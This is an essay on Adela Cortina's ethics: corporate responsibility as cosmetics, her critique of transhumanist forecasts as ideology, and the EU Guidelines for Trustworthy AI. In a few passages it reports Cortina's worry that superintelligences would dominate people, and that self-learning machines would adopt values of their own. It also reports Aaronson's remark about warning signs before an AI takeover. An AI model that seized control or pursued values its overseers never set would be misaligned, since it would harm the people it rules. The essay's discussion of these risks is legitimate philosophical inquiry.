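# Adela Cortina on ethics, ideology and cosmetics in artificial intelligence

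## Corporate responsibility as ethics or as cosmetics

Adela Cortina is a Spanish moral philosopher who has spent most of her career on what ethics can do inside institutions, especially companies. In 2024 she published *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* ("Ethics or ideology of artificial intelligence?"), a book about the moral language used about AI and the interests that some of it serves. She had asked much the same question about business for decades. Companies adopt codes, appoint ethics officers and report on their good works, and her writing on corporate responsibility is largely an attempt to distinguish when this changes what they do from when it only changes how they look.

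Cortina took her doctorate at Valencia in 1976 and became professor of ethics and political philosophy there in 1987, according to the speeches from her honorary doctorate at the University of Deusto, *Acto de investidura de la Profesora Dña. Adela Cortina Orts como Doctora* (Gómez-Bezares and Cortina, 2016). German grants took her to Munich and Frankfurt. She worked with Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, the founders of discourse ethics, and introduced their theory to the Spanish-speaking world. She directed ÉTNOR, a foundation for the ethics of business and organisations established in 1994. In 2008 she became the first woman to enter Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences. Her entry speech, *Lo justo como núcleo de las ciencias morales y políticas* (Cortina, 2008), is subtitled "a cordial version of discourse ethics". "Cordial" refers to the heart, because she thinks argument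 without feeling rarely leads people to hold themselves to a moral norm.

According to a biographical note printed with her October 2004 lecture *Ética de la empresa*, Cortina sat on the social council of Inditex, the clothing group that owns Zara. She therefore wrote about corporate ethics as a participant, with some knowledge of the practice and perhaps a stake in its reputation.

### Reaching agreement and getting one's way

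In discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if all those affected could accept it in free and informed dialogue. Kant asked each person to check alone whether a principle could hold for everyone, whereas Apel and Habermas want the people affected to check it together. The dialogue must be free and informed because workers who fear dismissal, or customers who do not know what they are buying, may agree to norms they would otherwise reject.

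The test rests on a distinction between communicative and strategic reason. Communicative reason seeks understanding with others, while strategic reason treats them as means or obstacles to one's own ends. Domingo García-Marzá, a professor of business ethics in Castellón, belongs to the circle of researchers around Cortina. In *De los códigos a las auditorías éticas* (2017), he explains that a listener in communicative reasoning assumes that the speaker is sincere, that what the speaker says is true, and that the speaker treats the listener as a person with equal rights.

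*Aprendiendo de la crisis. Una lectura ética*, Cortina's 2010 article on the financial crisis, describes a bank manager whose pay or promotion depends on clients putting money into certain funds. The manager will present the risk as reasonable and call every other option "conservative", a word that already sounds like a criticism. Cortina uses the case to illustrate perverse incentives, but it fits strategic reason just as well, since the manager can influence clients without saying anything false. A manager who reasoned communicatively would explain the foreseeable risks, disclose the bonus even though this would defeat the sales pitch, and let the client decide.

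This does not require companies to give up strategy. In the 2014 article *La RSC en perspectiva ética*, García-Marzá argues that institutions need both kinds of reason, and that their credibility depends on which one limits the other.

### Benevolence or profit?

The language of corporate social responsibility spread quickly around the turn of the century. The term refers to a company's voluntary attention to its social and environmental effects beyond what the law requires. In 1999 Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, proposed the Global Compact, a set of principles on human rights, labour and the environment for companies to adopt. The European Commission followed in 2001 with a Green Paper, a document meant to open a debate. In *¿'Marketing' con causa?*, an article for the newspaper El País on 5 November that year, Cortina (2001) observed that ethical codes, committees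 and audits were multiplying, and asked whether they came from companies' benevolence or their desire for profit.

Cortina rejects the view that morality and business are incompatible, which a former president of the French oil company Elf had expressed in the same newspaper. People often quote Adam Smith in support of that view, because he wrote that we expect our dinner from the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. Cortina agrees with Smith about exchange, but an economy also produces and distributes, and for that it needs people who keep contracts and care about quality, and institutions that others can rely on.

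Cortina's test case is cause marketing, in which a company supports a charity and uses that support in its publicity. The company can hardly lose, since it is investing in its image, in solidarity, or in both. The charity has more to worry about, because the company may gain a reputation for generosity while the charity's own reputation suffers.

Cortina sees three positions a charity, or anyone judging the alliance, might take. The pragmatic position follows the Spanish proverb that a miracle is welcome even if the devil performs it. People in need would almost certainly rather have the help, so the charity should contribute its expertise, let the company contribute the money, and not refuse just to stay morally pure. On the purist view, a charity does better to carry on with less money than to lose its credibility as a disinterested organisation. It may have spent decades earning that credibility,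 and the public sometimes distrusts charities too.

Cortina's own position is that companies are obliged to work with charities, because in a global economy much of the world's welfare depends on what companies do. She compares this work to a compulsory module in a degree, where the degree is corporate social responsibility. She therefore considers "solidarity" and "good cause" the wrong words. The company should look for the common interest of itself and everyone it affects, including people whom economic activity now excludes, and it may tell the public that it does so. She grants that all three positions are legitimate, but finds the pragmatic and purist ones one-sided and hers "truer", in Hegel's sense, because it includes and goes beyond them. Her position keeps the money that the pragmatist wants and drops the pose of generosity that the purist distrusts, since the company is only doing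 what it owes.

This settles a question about duty, but Cortina had opened with a question about motives, which she sets aside. A company that only wants the image can sign the same agreement with the same charity and print the same advertisement, and the article offers no way to identify such a company.

### Why a department is not enough

By 2004 companies were setting up more and more responsibility departments. On 5 October, Cortina opened ÉTNOR's yearly seminar with a lecture titled "Business ethics: not only social responsibility". The lecture shifts attention from what a company announces to how it makes decisions.

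Cortina begins by arguing that social responsibility, with its reporting on economic, social and environmental results, is one part of business ethics. The Commission's Green Paper had reversed this relation, describing courses in business ethics as covering only part of what social responsibility involves. She complains that nobody had bothered to explain what business ethics was, and suggests that the drafters may have had in mind a list of permitted and punishable acts. The distinction matters in practice because, if ethics required nothing beyond social responsibility, a company with a good report would have nothing left to do.

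Cortina then turns to the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who disliked the word "moral" because people took it for an ornament added to a life. He preferred to start from what we mean when we call someone demoralised, which is that the person is no longer in possession of himself. Morality in this sense is a person's own being in working order or, in Ortega's image, on its hinges. A demoralised company, like a door off its hinges, does not work properly. It reacts to events without creating anything. Cortina applies this to managers who grumble that they now have to do ethics on top of everything else. She concludes that setting up an ethics department will not put ethics into a company, because ethics is not a separate task.

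Cortina's view of ethics in companies goes back to a book she co-wrote in 1994, which describes ethics as a kind of knowledge that disposes people to make prudent and just decisions. A company has an ethical climate when people at every level know that its decisions usually follow certain values. To argue that this is prudent, she borrows Kant's idea that even a people of devils would prefer peace to war. Even beings with no moral sense, she adds, would prefer a company with shared values, because it works more efficiently and spends less on coordination and supervision.

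Cortina brings in justice by distinguishing between kinds of contract. A prudent company keeps its legal contracts. Writers on management also describe a psychological contract, by which a company tries to satisfy people's wishes and aspirations. Cortina finds this interesting but insufficient, because not every wish is legitimate and companies that stop there tend to satisfy those who are already best placed. A firm could, for example, delight its executives while treating its subcontractors badly. The moral contract, an idea she credits to García-Marzá, is the unwritten obligation to meet the legitimate expectations of everyone the company's activity affects. A company finds out which expectations are legitimate through dialogue with them. Cortina says certificates and measurements are useful, but keeping the moral contract is a matter of character.

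### Cosmetics and bureaucracy

*Etica de la empresa*, a set of slides on the website of the University of Azuay in Ecuador, warns that corporate responsibility becomes mere cosmetics or bureaucracy if it isn't rooted in business ethics. The slides have the same title as the lecture, but the word *cosmética* does not occur in the lecture. The title slide names both Ximena Moscoso and Cortina, and it is unclear who wrote the text.

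In a 2010 article, Cortina observes that the financial crisis broke out just when talk of social responsibility was flourishing in annual reports, indices and master's degrees. She asks whether this was cosmetics or ethics ("¿Era cosmética o ética?"). She argues that responsibility has to take root in an organisation's character to avoid being reduced to "cosmética" and "burocracia". Cosmetics is aimed at outsiders, while bureaucracy keeps insiders busy with procedures that don't affect decisions. Cosmetic ethics is ethical language or procedure that improves an organisation's image without changing how it decides. The usual English term, "ethics washing", also covers the use of such commitments to avoid regulation.

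She also writes here that companies earn a good reputation through good practice, not through social marketing that works as make-up. This sounds like a retreat from her position in 2001, when she defended social marketing as part of a company's duty. The two statements are compatible if publicity is acceptable when it describes something a company really does, but not when it covers for low pay or poor products. But her tone is harsher than it was in 2001, evidently because of the crisis.

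Cortina takes the crisis as evidence that many organisations had never absorbed the responsibility they talked about. García-Marzá says more bluntly that Spain leads the world in certificates and signed pacts, and that these did little against the crisis, fraud or corruption. He gives no figures for the ranking. The timing of the crisis does not show that any particular code was a sham. A bank could have taken its environmental pledges seriously and still have sold bad loans, because nobody had thought to write a pledge about loans. The crisis does show that organisations can produce many codes and reports and still make very bad decisions, so an outsider can learn little from the existence of these documents.

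### If ethics pays

Cortina has always held that ethics is also good business. In 2001 she described social responsibility as a bet on both ethics and profitability. Miguel Ruiz Muñoz, who teaches commercial law at the Carlos III University in Madrid, uses this kind of claim as an argument against business ethics as a whole in *Los negocios y el interés frente a la moral y el desinterés* (2013). His central example is Kant's shopkeeper, who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child, because word of cheating would drive customers away. The shopkeeper acts as duty requires, but from self-interest, so the honesty has no moral worth, and the same applies to a company that adopts ethics because it is profitable.

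Ruiz Muñoz also supports his suspicion by citing the jurist Gregorio Peces-Barba, who said that someone whose morality always coincides with his interests probably has none. Ruiz Muñoz thinks it plausible that codes multiplied because companies wanted to repair their image after scandals such as Enron and Parmalat and to head off stricter laws. In his view, morality belongs to individuals, and society should bind companies through legislation.

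Cortina replies, without defending the shopkeeper, that prudence and justice have to go together. Cortina and Conill (2014), in *La responsabilidad ética de la sociedad civil*, call the reasoning of Kant's devils "intelligent egoism". It explains why selfish people obey common rules and pay taxes, and it generates trust, but it is not yet freedom in Kant's full sense, which means giving oneself the law. In the 2010 article, Cortina argues that a people of devils can understand why those affected by a company matter to its survival. Only a "people of persons", with a sense of justice as well as intelligence, can see that those affected also matter in themselves.

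Cortina also rejects the premise that morality means disinterest. Disinterested conduct goes beyond duty, and nobody can demand it of everyone. Justice requires attention to the legitimate interests of all those affected, including the company's own. This answers a good part of the case against her. Ruiz Muñoz lists moral decisions that would ruin a business, such as hiring people who cannot do the job or buying from an unsuitable supplier to rescue that supplier, but these are acts of charity, which Cortina does not ask for.

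I think Cortina has the stronger argument on whether self-interested business can be moral. Ruiz Muñoz sometimes writes as if an act lost its moral worth merely by coinciding with self-interest. But in Kant's example, the shopkeeper's honesty lacks moral worth because profit is his motive, not merely because honesty is profitable. Ruiz Muñoz himself concedes, following the philosopher Michael Sandel, that duty and inclination often coexist and that Kant does not deny it, so making a profit does not prove bad faith.

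The reply helps much less if an outsider wants to know which kind of company this is. As long as justice and prudence recommend the same thing, devils and persons behave alike. They behave differently only when doing right by someone brings no return, for instance when the people harmed are too poor to be customers and too far away to make trouble. The more a defender of business ethics stresses that ethics pays, the less attention such cases get. It is also hard to say what the motive of a company with thousands of employees would be. Cortina holds that organisations have a moral character because they choose, justify their choices and answer for them. If so, it makes sense to examine how they do these things instead of guessing at their motives.

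### Four tests for a code

García-Marzá's 2017 scheme for organising a company builds on this idea. A code of ethics is only the first step, and the company adds responsibility reports, an ethics committee, a channel for suggestions and complaints, and an external ethical audit. His work and Cortina's together yield four tests for a code, though neither author sets them out as a list.

1. Those affected have a say in it. García-Marzá wants outside groups as well as employees on the ethics committee, bars members of the board of directors, and requires unanimous decisions. Unanimity protects the weaker members, but it also lets any one of them block a decision. In the 2014 article García-Marzá admits that a transnational company cannot bring in everyone it affects, let alone future generations. It can at least publish how it chose their representatives.

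2. It shapes decisions. Cortina wants responsibility in the "hard core" of management, and not as a kind of alms alongside low wages, poor products and precarious jobs. The thing to look for is a decision that came out differently because of the code.

3. It holds when it costs money. This is the test that separates Kant's shopkeeper from a just one. García-Marzá concedes that voluntary commitments seldom get far once they collide with the bottom line, and he insists that any profit from ethics must follow from its moral character, not the other way round. A company in a good year may never face this test, so a clean record can mean very little.

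4. Outsiders can verify it. García-Marzá's audit has three steps. The auditors compare the code with international agreements and with the company's own commitments and practices. They check facts such as the committee's budget, the number of its meetings, and how many complaints received an answer. Then they ask the affected groups how they see the company's conduct. The auditors should stand as far from the market as possible; he is scathing about consultancies that write a company's responsibility report and then verify it. In 2017 his own university was applying the proposal, but he reports no results, so it remains an open question whether such an audit would catch a company that pretends well.

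## Forecasts of superintelligence and immortality as ideology

In *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?*, Cortina (2024) turns to promises about the future. These are harder to audit than a company's claim to be responsible, because that claim describes present conduct, which an auditor can at least try to check.

In the prologue, Cortina describes two groups that demanded an ethics for AI. One feared the machines and wanted both protection from them and to use them as instruments for human benefit. The other, the enthusiasts, expected algorithms to make decisions in every area of social life. Some scientists went further and promised an end to disease, ageing and death, along with a new species, superior to ours, with love and compassion built in. Cortina puts the question "ethics or ideology?" only to the enthusiasts. She suspects that they call something science when it isn't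 to attract investment, shape people's thinking and even compete for world power.

The title is therefore narrower than it looks. Cortina's target, in chapter 3, is transhumanism, the movement to transform the human condition through technology. Some versions aim to create a new species or end death. She does not treat all talk of AI ethics as a front, and she largely endorses the European principles for AI. Much of chapter 3's argument already appears in her article *Los desafíos éticos del transhumanismo* (2022), which grew out of a talk she gave in May 2019.

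Cortina credits the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote that humanity as a whole could transcend itself. She traces the wish to transcend human limits back through the alchemists to the Mesopotamian story of Gilgamesh, who tried to defeat death. She sees two main branches of transhumanism today. Biological transhumanists want to improve people through medicine and genetics. The cybernetic branch, which includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, wants to merge people with machines or to leave the body behind, and it expects superintelligence, meaning machines more intelligent than any human. Critics often accuse transhumanists of lacking humility. Cortina thinks this criticism fails because transhumanists regard boldness as a condition of progress, and she asks instead whether what they promise is science.

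### The limit that Kant set

Kant found that reason runs into contradictions when it makes claims about the world as a whole, such as whether there was a first cause. Each side can argue its case, and no observation could decide between them. Cortina concludes from this that a claim no actual or possible experience could test may be true or false but is not science, and that anyone who presents it as science puts it out of reach of criticism.

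This mistake is called *metábasis eis állo génos*, Greek for "crossing into another kind". It means taking an idea from a field where experience can check it and applying it where experience can't. Cortina's example is Newton, who appealed to God to explain space. Kant allowed people to sketch the whole, or the future, as a guide for further research, but not to present the sketch as established fact.

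Cortina's main modern example is Kurzweil's forecast that the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours, will arrive in 2045, a date he bases on the exponential growth of information technology. She would call the forecast utopian, but not scientific. She accepts that medicine can lengthen lives and postpone death from disease, and that technology can enhance some human capacities. But she considers it illegitimate to leap from these real advances to immortality, perpetual health and superintelligence, or even to general AI, which could deal with problems of every kind as people do. Transhumanists need this leap to look scientific because their public credibility depends on it. She concludes that a scientific utopia is "simplemente un engaño" (simply a deception).

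Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 is an odd example of a claim beyond all possible experience, since anyone alive in 2046 will be able to see whether he was right. By naming a date, he risked being proved wrong in a way that nobody does with a theory about the first cause of the world. Cortina's weaker charge, that such promises lack a sufficient scientific basis, fits his forecast much better, because people can have very little reason to believe a forecast now even if they can eventually test it.

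"Deception" is a strong word for these forecasts. In her first chapter, Cortina distinguishes error, the opposite of truth, from lying, the opposite of truthfulness. Someone who sincerely believes the singularity will arrive in 2045 and turns out to be wrong has made an error. He can fairly be blamed for overstating his certainty, which would mislead the public even if the singularity arrived on schedule. In practice, her rule that the first duty of science is not to deceive then requires forecasters to make clear which part of a forecast rests on evidence and which part is hope.

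### Who gains from the promise

Cortina next draws on Marx and the Frankfurt School, the tradition of critical theory to which Habermas belongs. In this tradition, ideology means a distorted picture of reality that serves the interests of the powerful and makes their domination seem legitimate, not just a set of political beliefs. Criticising an ideology means showing both the distortion and the interests behind it.

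In 1968 Habermas wrote the essay "Science and Technology as 'Ideology'" in dialogue with the philosopher Herbert Marcuse. In Marx's scheme, science and technology were supposed to serve as productive forces. As Cortina summarises the essay, Habermas showed that they had also become part of what makes domination look legitimate. Habermas and Apel held that human knowledge grows out of a technical interest in control and a practical interest in understanding between people. Technology comes from the technical interest, but people should decide what to use it for by talking to each other. This view applies the distinction between strategic and communicative reason to science.

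Promises can corrupt that conversation without silencing anyone. A voter who believes that machines will abolish death within a generation has less reason to ask who owns the machines, or what hospitals should spend their money on in the meantime. Cortina suspects the arms and pharmaceutical industries, and large platforms that raise a lot of money by influencing public opinion through social networks. She does not trace any particular investment to a particular promise, though, so this remains a plausible suspicion.

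Cortina finds further grounds in California for suspecting that these forecasts are ideology. In their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron of the University of Westminster described a paradoxical mixture of left-wing and right-wing ideas in Silicon Valley. It combined American neoliberalism with a hopeful technological determinism, the belief that technology determines the course of history. Cortina adds hippie rebellion and psychedelic fantasy to this mixture. She finds it suspicious that transhumanism has become established in the same place since the mid-2000s, with very rich companies joining in and institutes opening around Palo Alto. Google and NASA sponsored the Singularity University, founded in 2008.

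Vaccari (2020) notices the same move in *Por qué no soy transhumanista*, which divides the history of transhumanism into two phases. In the 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom attempted a proper philosophical defence of the movement, which Vaccari considers a failure. The movement then allied itself with the Californian ideology and adopted the language of Silicon Valley entrepreneurs. If Vaccari is right, transhumanists attracted investors after failing to produce good arguments, which is roughly what one would expect from Cortina's theory.

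Forecasts that present superintelligence and immortality as inevitable leave the people affected with nothing to decide. Cortina shares some of this determinism, since she calls the world of AI "irreversible" in her opening chapter. But she leaves open how people will live in it, and whether they will use intelligent systems as instruments or let the systems replace them.

Having an interest in a forecast does not make the forecast false. A drug company has a strong interest in its vaccine, and the vaccine may still work well. The same forecast can also serve opposite interests. Cortina counts Bostrom among the cybernetic transhumanists but notes that he warns of the dangers of superintelligence. One person may predict superintelligence in order to slow it down and another in order to sell shares in it, but their motives don't affect whether the prediction is true.

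Cortina's question about interests therefore depends on her question about science, because she can call a promise ideology in her own sense only after showing on other grounds that it is distorted. Her argument follows this order, since it is the illegitimate leap that, in her words, "provoca sospechas" (arouses suspicion). The order is easy to lose, however. Martínez-Villa (2026), in *Reseña*, a review of the book, admires the Kantian argument but lists the ideology behind the technology as the first challenge. In that order, the critique could consist of suspicion alone. Knowing who profits is still useful, because it helps explain why a poorly supported claim stays in circulation and helps one decide how hard to check it.

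### A democratic transhumanism

Cortina also asks which ethics the transhumanists appeal to when they call their project good, or even a moral duty. It could be an individualist ethics, in which each person is free to pursue enhancement and owes little to anyone else. She prefers an ethics of mutual recognition, based on the idea that we become persons only because others recognise us as worth listening to. On that view, progress has to strengthen people's ties to one another as well as their abilities.

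James Hughes, who is plainly not a Silicon Valley libertarian, complicates this contrast. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argues for a "democratic transhumanism" that combines enhancement with social democracy. He holds that the technologies must be safe and available to everyone, that individuals must have rights over their own bodies, and that the state must intervene so that the benefits are not limited to an elite.

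Cortina first responded, in the 2022 article, by asking whether such statements were ethically grounded or just politically correct. That question is about sincerity and does not refute Hughes. By 2024 she had a better reply, arguing that transhumanists may well promote public debate, but if the public's information is false because the promises lack a scientific basis, their discourse legitimates ideology, "lo quiera o no" (whether it means to or not).

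This reply comes directly from discourse ethics, which requires dialogue to be informed as well as free. Suppose a citizens' assembly has to divide a budget between care for the elderly and research on immortality, and an expert tells its members that death will be optional by 2045. Even if everyone may speak, nobody is pressured and nobody lies, the vote has very little value because the members were not properly informed.

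However, Cortina's reply works only where the information is false, so it answers Hughes's predictions but hardly addresses his politics. If the assembly were discussing a gene therapy that had passed its trials, his demands for safety and equal access would be the right ones, and Cortina would have no reason to object to them.

Some of Cortina's other objections would hold even if the forecasts were true. She asks whether we could have a duty to create a superior species that would have ours at its mercy. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the Savage can at least refuse the happy society and choose a natural life, with its illness and death. People ruled by superintelligences would have no such choice, and no hope of a revolution. Bostrom advises building good values into the machines, but Cortina answers that machines able to learn for themselves would come to propose their own values,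 and nobody can guarantee what those would be. These dangers are serious only if superintelligence is possible, so she has to argue both that it has no scientific basis and that, even if it did, there would be no duty to build it.

She also asks whether such beings deserve vast resources while people suffer from war, poverty and forced migration. This objection is most persuasive if the promises are empty. If the research produced cheap medicines along the way, it might help the poor a good deal, and Cortina herself wants the benefits of AI to be used to address these problems.

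### Living forever and measuring machines

Cortina treats immortality, superintelligence and general AI as all requiring the same leap, but they don't belong together because the evidence for them differs so much.

Literal immortality comes close to Kant's limit, because nobody can observe that a person has lived forever, only that the person is not dead yet. José Luis Cordeiro and David Wood, whom Cortina cites, expect the "death of death" by 2045. To test their forecast, one would first have to replace it with a more modest claim, such as that the risk of dying stops rising with age.

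Researchers can already measure what AI systems do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they took human testers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original plot. In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the models were still improving fast, though their abilities were getting harder to measure. A forecast about the time horizon can be proved wrong within the year, so it meets Kant's standard for such claims.

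That same month the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann stated the original hypothesis, which concerns a function closely tied to the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof includes 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

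Some sceptics had named this kind of result in advance as a warning sign. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists, himself included, said there would be warning signs before an AI takeover, and that the time to panic would be when they appeared. One example was AI solving the Millennium Problems, a list of open questions in mathematics that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson has little patience with people who now ask for a different sign.

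Cortina's judgement on general AI has not held up well. In 2024 she wrote that existing AI was still the "special" kind, which carries out specific tasks, and gave the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as examples. She wrote that general AI was not scientific "hoy por hoy" ("as of today"), a phrase missing from the corresponding sentence in her 2022 article. In that article she also wrote that no evidence existed that superintelligence without a biological body would ever be possible. Adding the phrase improved her position, because it turned a verdict about the limits of science into a judgement about the present that new evidence could overturn.

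By late 2026, a category made for a chess computer no longer fit models that write software and prove theorems, and forecasts of general AI had a measured trend behind them. The trend could still slow down, and it is better evidence about software than about most other work. It also cannot support the specific date of 2045. But disagreement about how far the trend will go is empirical, and Cortina can no longer dismiss one side as unscientific.

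Progress in AI gives much less support to the forecast of immortality. Transhumanists may say that a superintelligence would cure ageing, so every advance in AI brings the end of death closer. This argument uses AI's success in mathematics to support a claim about medicine. A computer can check a proof without trials on people, but a treatment for ageing has to be tested on people, who take decades to age. Kant's warning about crossing from one field into another applies much better here than it did to Kurzweil's date.

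### "No es inteligente"

On 29 October 2026 Cortina opened a conference at the Polytechnic University of Cartagena on ethics in the university. According to the university's report, *Adela Cortina, en la I Jornada de Ética en la Universidad* (2026), she said that AI cannot define the ends worth pursuing because it is not intelligent ("porque no es inteligente"), and that intelligence belongs exclusively to human beings.

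This is hard to reconcile with her book, where Cortina defines intelligence in the broad sense as the capacity to pursue goals, plan, foresee consequences and use tools, or more briefly, to solve problems with instruments. She is even willing to speak of intelligence in animals and plants. By that definition the systems of late 2026 are clearly intelligent, and both the time horizons and the Riemann proof are direct evidence against what she said in Cartagena.

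She probably had a narrower sense in mind. In the book she relies on the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer manipulates symbols without knowing what they mean. Cortina takes from him the view that meaning requires a body, and concludes that general intelligence does too. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis cannot show that the machine understood it, so it does not refute Searle's point about meaning. The inference from meaning to ability looks much weaker, since systems without a human body now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for over 150 years.

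Cortina also holds that a machine could only behave "as if" it felt something. If no behaviour could count as evidence of feeling, her denial that machines can feel is, by her own Kantian standard, no more scientific than the transhumanists' hopes. This is not a problem if she presents it as philosophy.

The proof has little bearing on her claim about ends. Alpöge wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true, as had generations of mathematicians before him, so the models did not have to work out that the question was worth asking. METR's tests of judgement come closer to what Cortina means. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit her view for now, but models have closed many such gaps in performance, so the results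 do not show that models are "incapable".

Discourse ethics gives Cortina a better reason than the one she offered in Cartagena. If an end is legitimate only when those affected agree to it, a machine cannot decide it for them, however well it argues, though it could advise them, perhaps very well. Unless machines were themselves persons with a place in the dialogue, which Cortina considers extremely improbable, people would still have to choose their own ends even if AI were far more intelligent than they are.

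## The European guidelines for trustworthy AI

If people have to choose what AI is for, they need principles to choose by. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group to write some, and on 8 April 2019 the group's 52 members published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Cortina discussed them a month later in *Ética de la inteligencia artificial* (Cortina Orts, 2019), an address to Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences, and reused much of it in chapter 4 of her book. She welcomes the Guidelines and writes that public bodies help to fulfil Hegel's dream of morality taking shape in institutions when they take responsibility for the ethics of AI.

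Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who belonged to the group, was much less pleased. Within a day of publication he called the guidelines "ethics washing". He accepted most of the principles but objected to who had shaped the text and what they had taken out of it.

### What the experts wrote

Under the Guidelines, AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Ethical AI respects principles and values that can demand more than the law does. Robustness is separate because people with good intentions can still do harm, for instance with a medical system that works in the laboratory but fails in a hospital. The group left the legal component mostly to lawyers and concentrated on the other two.

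It chose four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a particular result. From these principles the group derived seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about the system and step in when necessary.
2. Technical robustness and safety.
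3. Privacy and data governance.
4. Transparency, including about the fact that one is dealing with a machine.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.
6. Environmental and societal well-being.
7. Accountability: somebody answers for the system and for the harm it does.

Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, criticise how the group arrived at this text but find it "remarkably concrete". Developers should check, for example, whether a technology affects fundamental rights such as freedom of expression before they build it. Companies adopt the guidelines voluntarily and face no penalty if they don't.

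### Five principles

Cortina organizes her discussion around five principles. Martínez-Villa presents them as Cortina's model, but Cortina credits AI4People, a group at the Atomium European Institute that published its framework in December 2018. Four of the principles were already classics of applied ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. AI4People added the fifth, explicability.

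Doing good, or beneficence, means using AI to benefit all human beings and the sustainability of the planet. The Guidelines do not include it among their four principles, although their requirement on well-being partly overlaps with it. The principle of doing no harm implies that we should not do everything we are able to do. Cortina applies it mainly to privacy and to companies that use personal data for purposes the person never agreed to.

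Cortina discusses jobs under the principle of justice, which requires a fair distribution of AI's benefits. She expects the profits to go to large technology companies and the regions where they are based, while places that only use the technology suffer the losses. She lists several proposals, including a basic income, a tax on robots, and giving every member of a community a share in the robots, but does not choose between them.

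Autonomy is the foundation for the rest. Cortina uses the word in Kant's sense, in which an autonomous being gives itself laws that it could want for all humanity. A self-driving car does not do this and only functions as if it were autonomous, so it cannot be responsible for anything. When a decision affects someone's life, a person must therefore make the final decision and be ready to give reasons for it.

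### Why did Sarah Wysocki lose her job?

Cortina explains explicability through a case from *Weapons of Math Destruction* by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In 2007 Adrian Fenty, the mayor of Washington, D.C., set out to improve the city's failing schools. Most people assumed that pupils were learning too little because their teachers taught badly. Michelle Rhee, who ran the schools, commissioned an evaluation tool called IMPACT and dismissed the teachers who scored below a certain level. The intention was respectable, since pupils' results in maths and reading looked more objective than the judgment of assessors, who have friends and prejudices.

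Sarah Wysocki's head teacher, her pupils and their parents all thought she was an excellent teacher. She lost her job after receiving a very low score for maths and language, which made up half of her evaluation. When she asked how the score had been calculated, Mathematica, the consultancy that had produced the algorithm, could not tell her because it subcontracted the analysis to programmers and statisticians. In Cortina's account, a private school that did not leave hiring to machines was happy to take her.

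Cortina starts from discourse ethics, which holds that people are entitled to take part in discussing what affects them. They can't do so without understanding it, so they need to know who built an algorithm, with what aims and with what biases. Wysocki also needed to know how the algorithm produced her score. For example, a score based on pupils' progress would be unfairly low for a teacher whose pupils arrived with inflated marks from the year before. She could point this out only if she knew how the score was calculated.

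Cortina also concludes that humans must supervise such systems, if only for efficiency, since Washington lost a good teacher. But Washington already had a human in charge, Rhee, who decided to dismiss everyone below the line, and half of Wysocki's evaluation did not depend on test scores. Nobody had both the authority to set Wysocki's score aside and enough information to see that they should.

This weakens one of the safeguards Cortina cites. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer who gives an algorithm half the weight in a decision and has a manager sign the letter can argue that the decision was not solely automated.

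According to Cortina, Wysocki faced a black box largely because the people who ran the system had passed the work along and nobody could account for it. A duty to keep and disclose records would have solved much of that. Cortina acknowledges that generative AI is a harder case because even its makers often can't explain what it does. Klöver and Fanta note that the Guidelines call for explanations wherever AI has a decisive effect on people's lives, but don't make clear how developers should provide them before researchers have solved the problem.

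### Ethics as a selling point

Cortina cares most about the Guidelines' attempt to join technical progress to ethics. The experts expected that trustworthy products would give Europe a competitive advantage and help it become a world leader. She calls this "responsible competitiveness" and recognises the idea from the 2001 Green Paper, in which the Commission invited companies to take on social responsibility so that Europe could have the most competitive and dynamic economy in the world, with better jobs and more social cohesion. Although she complained in 2004 that the Commission had misunderstood business ethics in the Green Paper, she now praises the paper for bringing together what is just and what is expedient, "como así tiene que seguir siendo" (as must remain the case).

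The comparison is less encouraging than Cortina makes it sound. Eighteen years after the Green Paper, she said in her address that Europe was "painfully" behind China and the United States. Social responsibility may have had nothing to do with that, but the precedent hardly supports a similar forecast now. Cortina asks what evidence transhumanists have for their forecasts and who gains from the promise, but she doesn't ask this about the forecast that ethics will make Europe competitive, which also comes from people who would like it to be true.

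Cortina sees competition as an obstacle, because a company that holds back a harmful product knows that others will sell it anyway, perhaps from countries with laxer rules. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Almost 1,800 people signed it within ten days. Cortina thinks a pause would make sense only if all the countries with large platforms joined it, because otherwise the most scrupulous would fall behind and the leaders would work even harder. She therefore doubts that the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the worldwide spread of European rules, will have much influence on AI.

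But if ethics were reliably a competitive advantage, nobody would need to worry about rivals who ignore it. Both of her claims can be true in different markets. A hospital may well pay more for diagnostic software it can trust, whereas a laboratory that stops training its next model gives its rivals a lead. A choice like the laboratory's would test whether Kant's shopkeeper acts from duty or self-interest.

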